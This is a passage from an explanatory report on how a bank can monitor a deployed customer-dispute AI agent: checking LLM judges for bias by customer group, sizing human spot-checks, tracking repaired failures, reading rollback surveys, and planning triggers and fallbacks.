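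The failure rate a judge reports can be correct overall but wrong for each group. Suppose owners bring three quarters of the small-business disputes and employees bring the rest. If the judge understates the failure rate by five percentage points for owners and overstates it by 15 for employees, the two errors cancel exactly. *A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026) describes several known biases of this kind in judges that choose between two answers, including a preference for answers from their own model family. It proposes a correction that covers many groups at once and reports that this improved the judges' predictions of human preferences. These biases give the bank reason to use a judge from a different supplier than the agent's and to check the judge's errors separately for each customer group.

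Small groups have few human checks, which limits the correction. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) presents software that does not report corrected results with fewer than 15 human-labelled cases, partly because earlier work had found the correction unreliable with very few labels. In about 3.7 million simulated trials, the corrected tests kept false positives under control, whereas tests on uncorrected judge scores did not. Meeting the 15-case minimum gives little protection by itself. If the agent fails on 14% of a group's disputes, 15 random cases still have about a one-in-ten chance of containing no failures.

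Staff have to check a random sample of cases, including those the judge passed. If they check only the cases the judge flags, they can find false alarms but not the failures it missed. They should also make their own decision on each case before they see the judge's. A new policy or customer group can change the judge's mistakes as well as the agent's, so the bank needs fresh human checks after every such change.

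### Keeping old failures from returning

A repaired fault can return when someone edits the agent's instructions or the supplier updates the model. *Failure-Centered Runtime Evaluation for Deployed Trilingual Public-Space Agents* (Meng, 2026) proposes keeping a lasting record of each confirmed failure and testing for it again after later changes. The study's system is a digital receptionist in the lobby of an international financial institution. It answers visitors in Mandarin, Cantonese and English, on a screen and aloud, so other people in the lobby may hear a bad answer.

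Meng asked the receptionist 27 questions in each of its three languages. An automated judge scored each of the 81 answers out of 24, based on eight qualities such as accuracy and suitability for a public space. The average was high, at 23.15, but scores differed between languages on 14 of the 27 questions, and by at least three points on five of them. The largest difference was nine points, with 24 in English, 23 in Mandarin and 15 in Cantonese. No language was always the worst; on another question, Cantonese scored 24 and English 19.

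The judge's other outputs were less useful. It labelled three of the four answers that scored below 20 points "excellent", including the two worst. It also gave all 81 answers full marks for consistency between languages, because it read each answer alone and couldn't compare them. A bank that uses a judge to check whether owners and employees get equal treatment should show it matching cases from both groups together.

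These results are weak evidence about the languages themselves. Meng had no systematic human ratings to compare with the judge's, so some of the differences may be the judge's errors. The questions were also prepared in advance rather than asked by visitors.

The proposed procedure has four steps. Staff record the failure along with the question, language, model and version of the instructions. Developers make the smallest repair they can. They then rerun the original case, similar cases and the versions in the other languages. Staff close the record only after three consecutive rounds with neither the original failure nor a new one from the same source. Meng acknowledges not yet having measured whether this keeps old failures from returning.

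Three rounds may be too few for an agent whose results vary from run to run. If the agent still fails 30% of the time on a dispute it supposedly now handles correctly, it has a 34% chance of passing three times in a row. To show with 95% confidence that it fails less than 10% of the time, the bank would need 29 passes in a row. The similar cases in each round add some evidence, but for a serious error the bank should probably run the original case 29 times before closing the record. It should then keep the case in the set it reruns after every update.

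### What the rollback figures can show

Sinch, which sells customer communications software, reports in *Production is where the real story starts* (2026) that 74% of surveyed companies with a live customer-facing agent had shut one down or rolled it back because of a governance failure. The figure was 81% among companies that called their safeguards fully mature. The most common reason, cited by 31% of respondents, was exposure of personal data.

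Companies with mature safeguards may detect failures that others miss, as Sinch thinks, but its survey can't show this. Those companies may have built strong safeguards because they had already suffered a failure. They may also run more agents. If each agent independently had a 30% chance of a rollback, a company with four agents would have a 76% chance of at least one, even with the same monitoring as a company with one agent. Sinch's figures for financial services give some support to the explanation that they run more agents, since firms there with more mature safeguards were also further along in deploying them.

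The survey covered 2,527 managers at companies with at least 1,000 employees, recruited through an independent panel, according to Sinch's *About “The AI Production Paradox” research* (2026). Respondents rated their own safeguards, and their answers don't show how many agents each company ran, how long the agents had run or how much harm the failures caused. Sinch also benefits commercially if companies believe they need better communications infrastructure. A bank can't use the 74% as its chance of a rollback, or the 81% as evidence that safeguards work or fail.

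A rollback doesn't usually mean a company has given up on agents. ITPro's *AI agents aren't cutting it in customer service* reports that 98% of survey respondents planned to spend more on AI. For the bank, the survey is mainly a reason to prepare for a rollback.

### Choosing a response the bank can carry out

The quickest signals are also the least certain, so the response to them should cause little disruption if the alarm is false. A change in the case mix justifies reading some files, but not taking the agent away from customers it may be serving well. A confirmed serious error justifies immediate action, even though one event is weak evidence of how often such errors happen.

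A rule that stops the whole agent after any serious error may suit a 30-day trial but is hard to sustain at higher volumes. If serious errors occur in one dispute out of 2,000 and the agent handles 1,000 a week, the rule would stop it about every two weeks. The bank could instead immediately block the type of action involved, such as paying credits, and withdraw the agent if the cause could affect other actions. The agent shouldn't do this work if a serious error every two weeks is more harm than the bank can accept.

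Rolling back to the previous version helps only if the new version caused the problem. If the agent fails because customers have changed, the old version will probably fail too. After a policy change, the old version may do worse, because its instructions may still contain the 60-day deadline. The bank should record which policies and customer groups each old version has passed tests for, and remove a version from the list of fallbacks when it no longer has a valid use.

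Staff are the other fallback, but they may not have time for the work. In the earlier example, staff could settle 12 disputes an hour, or 480 in a 40-hour week. If the agent hands over 10% of its 1,000 weekly disputes, staff can take another 380, which is enough to cover the 50 from accountants. If the bank stops the agent completely, the backlog grows by 520 disputes a week while customers wait and any legal deadlines keep running. If the agent can still safely record complaints and collect documents, and this halves the time staff spend on each dispute, they could settle 960 a week and the backlog would grow by only 40.

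With these invented limits, the bank's plan could be:

| Trigger | Response | Owner | Fallback and its load |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The case mix predicts success below 80% for small businesses, or tool calls per case rise by half | Investigate: read 50 cases within two days | Monitoring analyst | The agent continues; the analyst keeps two days free |
| Handovers or repeat contacts double in one group | Add review: staff approve that group's decisions before they take effect | Head of the dispute team | Up to 50 reviews a week for a group the size of the accountants |
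| The sequential test raises an alarm for one group | Narrow the scope: the agent stops deciding that group's disputes | Head of the dispute team | Staff decide the 50 disputes a week, within their spare capacity of 380 |
| A serious error occurs | Narrow the scope: block the action involved and look for other affected customers | Employee on duty, day or night | Staff carry out the blocked action, most urgent cases first |
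| Failures jump after a release, or a serious error's cause could affect other actions | Roll back | Engineer on duty | The previous version if its tests are still valid; otherwise the agent only collects documents and staff decide 960 disputes a week |
| The model, policy, tools, customer groups or permissions change, or the evidence expires | Re-validate before the agent works under the new conditions | Validation lead, independent of the launch | The current version continues within its tested scope; staff take the rest |

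Each owner needs a deputy and the technical access to act alone. After a rollback, the validation lead decides when the agent may return. It then restarts at an earlier stage of the release plan instead of at full volume.

The bank's existing incident procedures may not cover these events. Legal 500's *Managing AI After Approval* (2026) points out that an unauthorised transaction or a harmful wrong answer may not count as a reportable data breach but can still create legal liability. It advises companies to decide beforehand when to involve lawyers, what evidence to preserve and when to suspend the system, and then to rehearse the process. The bank's rehearsal should include routing a day's disputes to staff. If the queue is still growing in the afternoon, the bank needs more staff or a smaller role for the agent before it can rely on staff as a fallback.
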